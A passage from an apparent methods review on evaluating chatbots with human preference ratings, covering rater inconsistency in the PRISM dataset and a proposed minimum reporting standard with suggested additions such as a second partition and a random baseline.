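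Rater inconsistency is another gap. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where the same person had scored the same chatbot's identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They found 44 such pairs of ratings, with gaps of up to 90 points. Because they didn't look for smaller gaps, the count doesn't measure how common inconsistency is. Such inconsistency would widen the uncertainty that the standard asks researchers to report, but readers couldn't tell whether the uncertainty came from disagreement within a subgroup or from careless rating. Retesting some raters would help distinguish the two.

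Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum reporting standard that covers some of what the four items omit. It includes how researchers sampled people, how they collected the judgments and candidate responses, how they obtained the model's answers, and how many people each subgroup score represents. It doesn't include a second partition or a random baseline, but researchers could add both to the four items. A second partition, fixed in advance, would expose the always-long chatbot if it separated people by the length they want. A random baseline would show whether a low worst-group score reflected more than chance.
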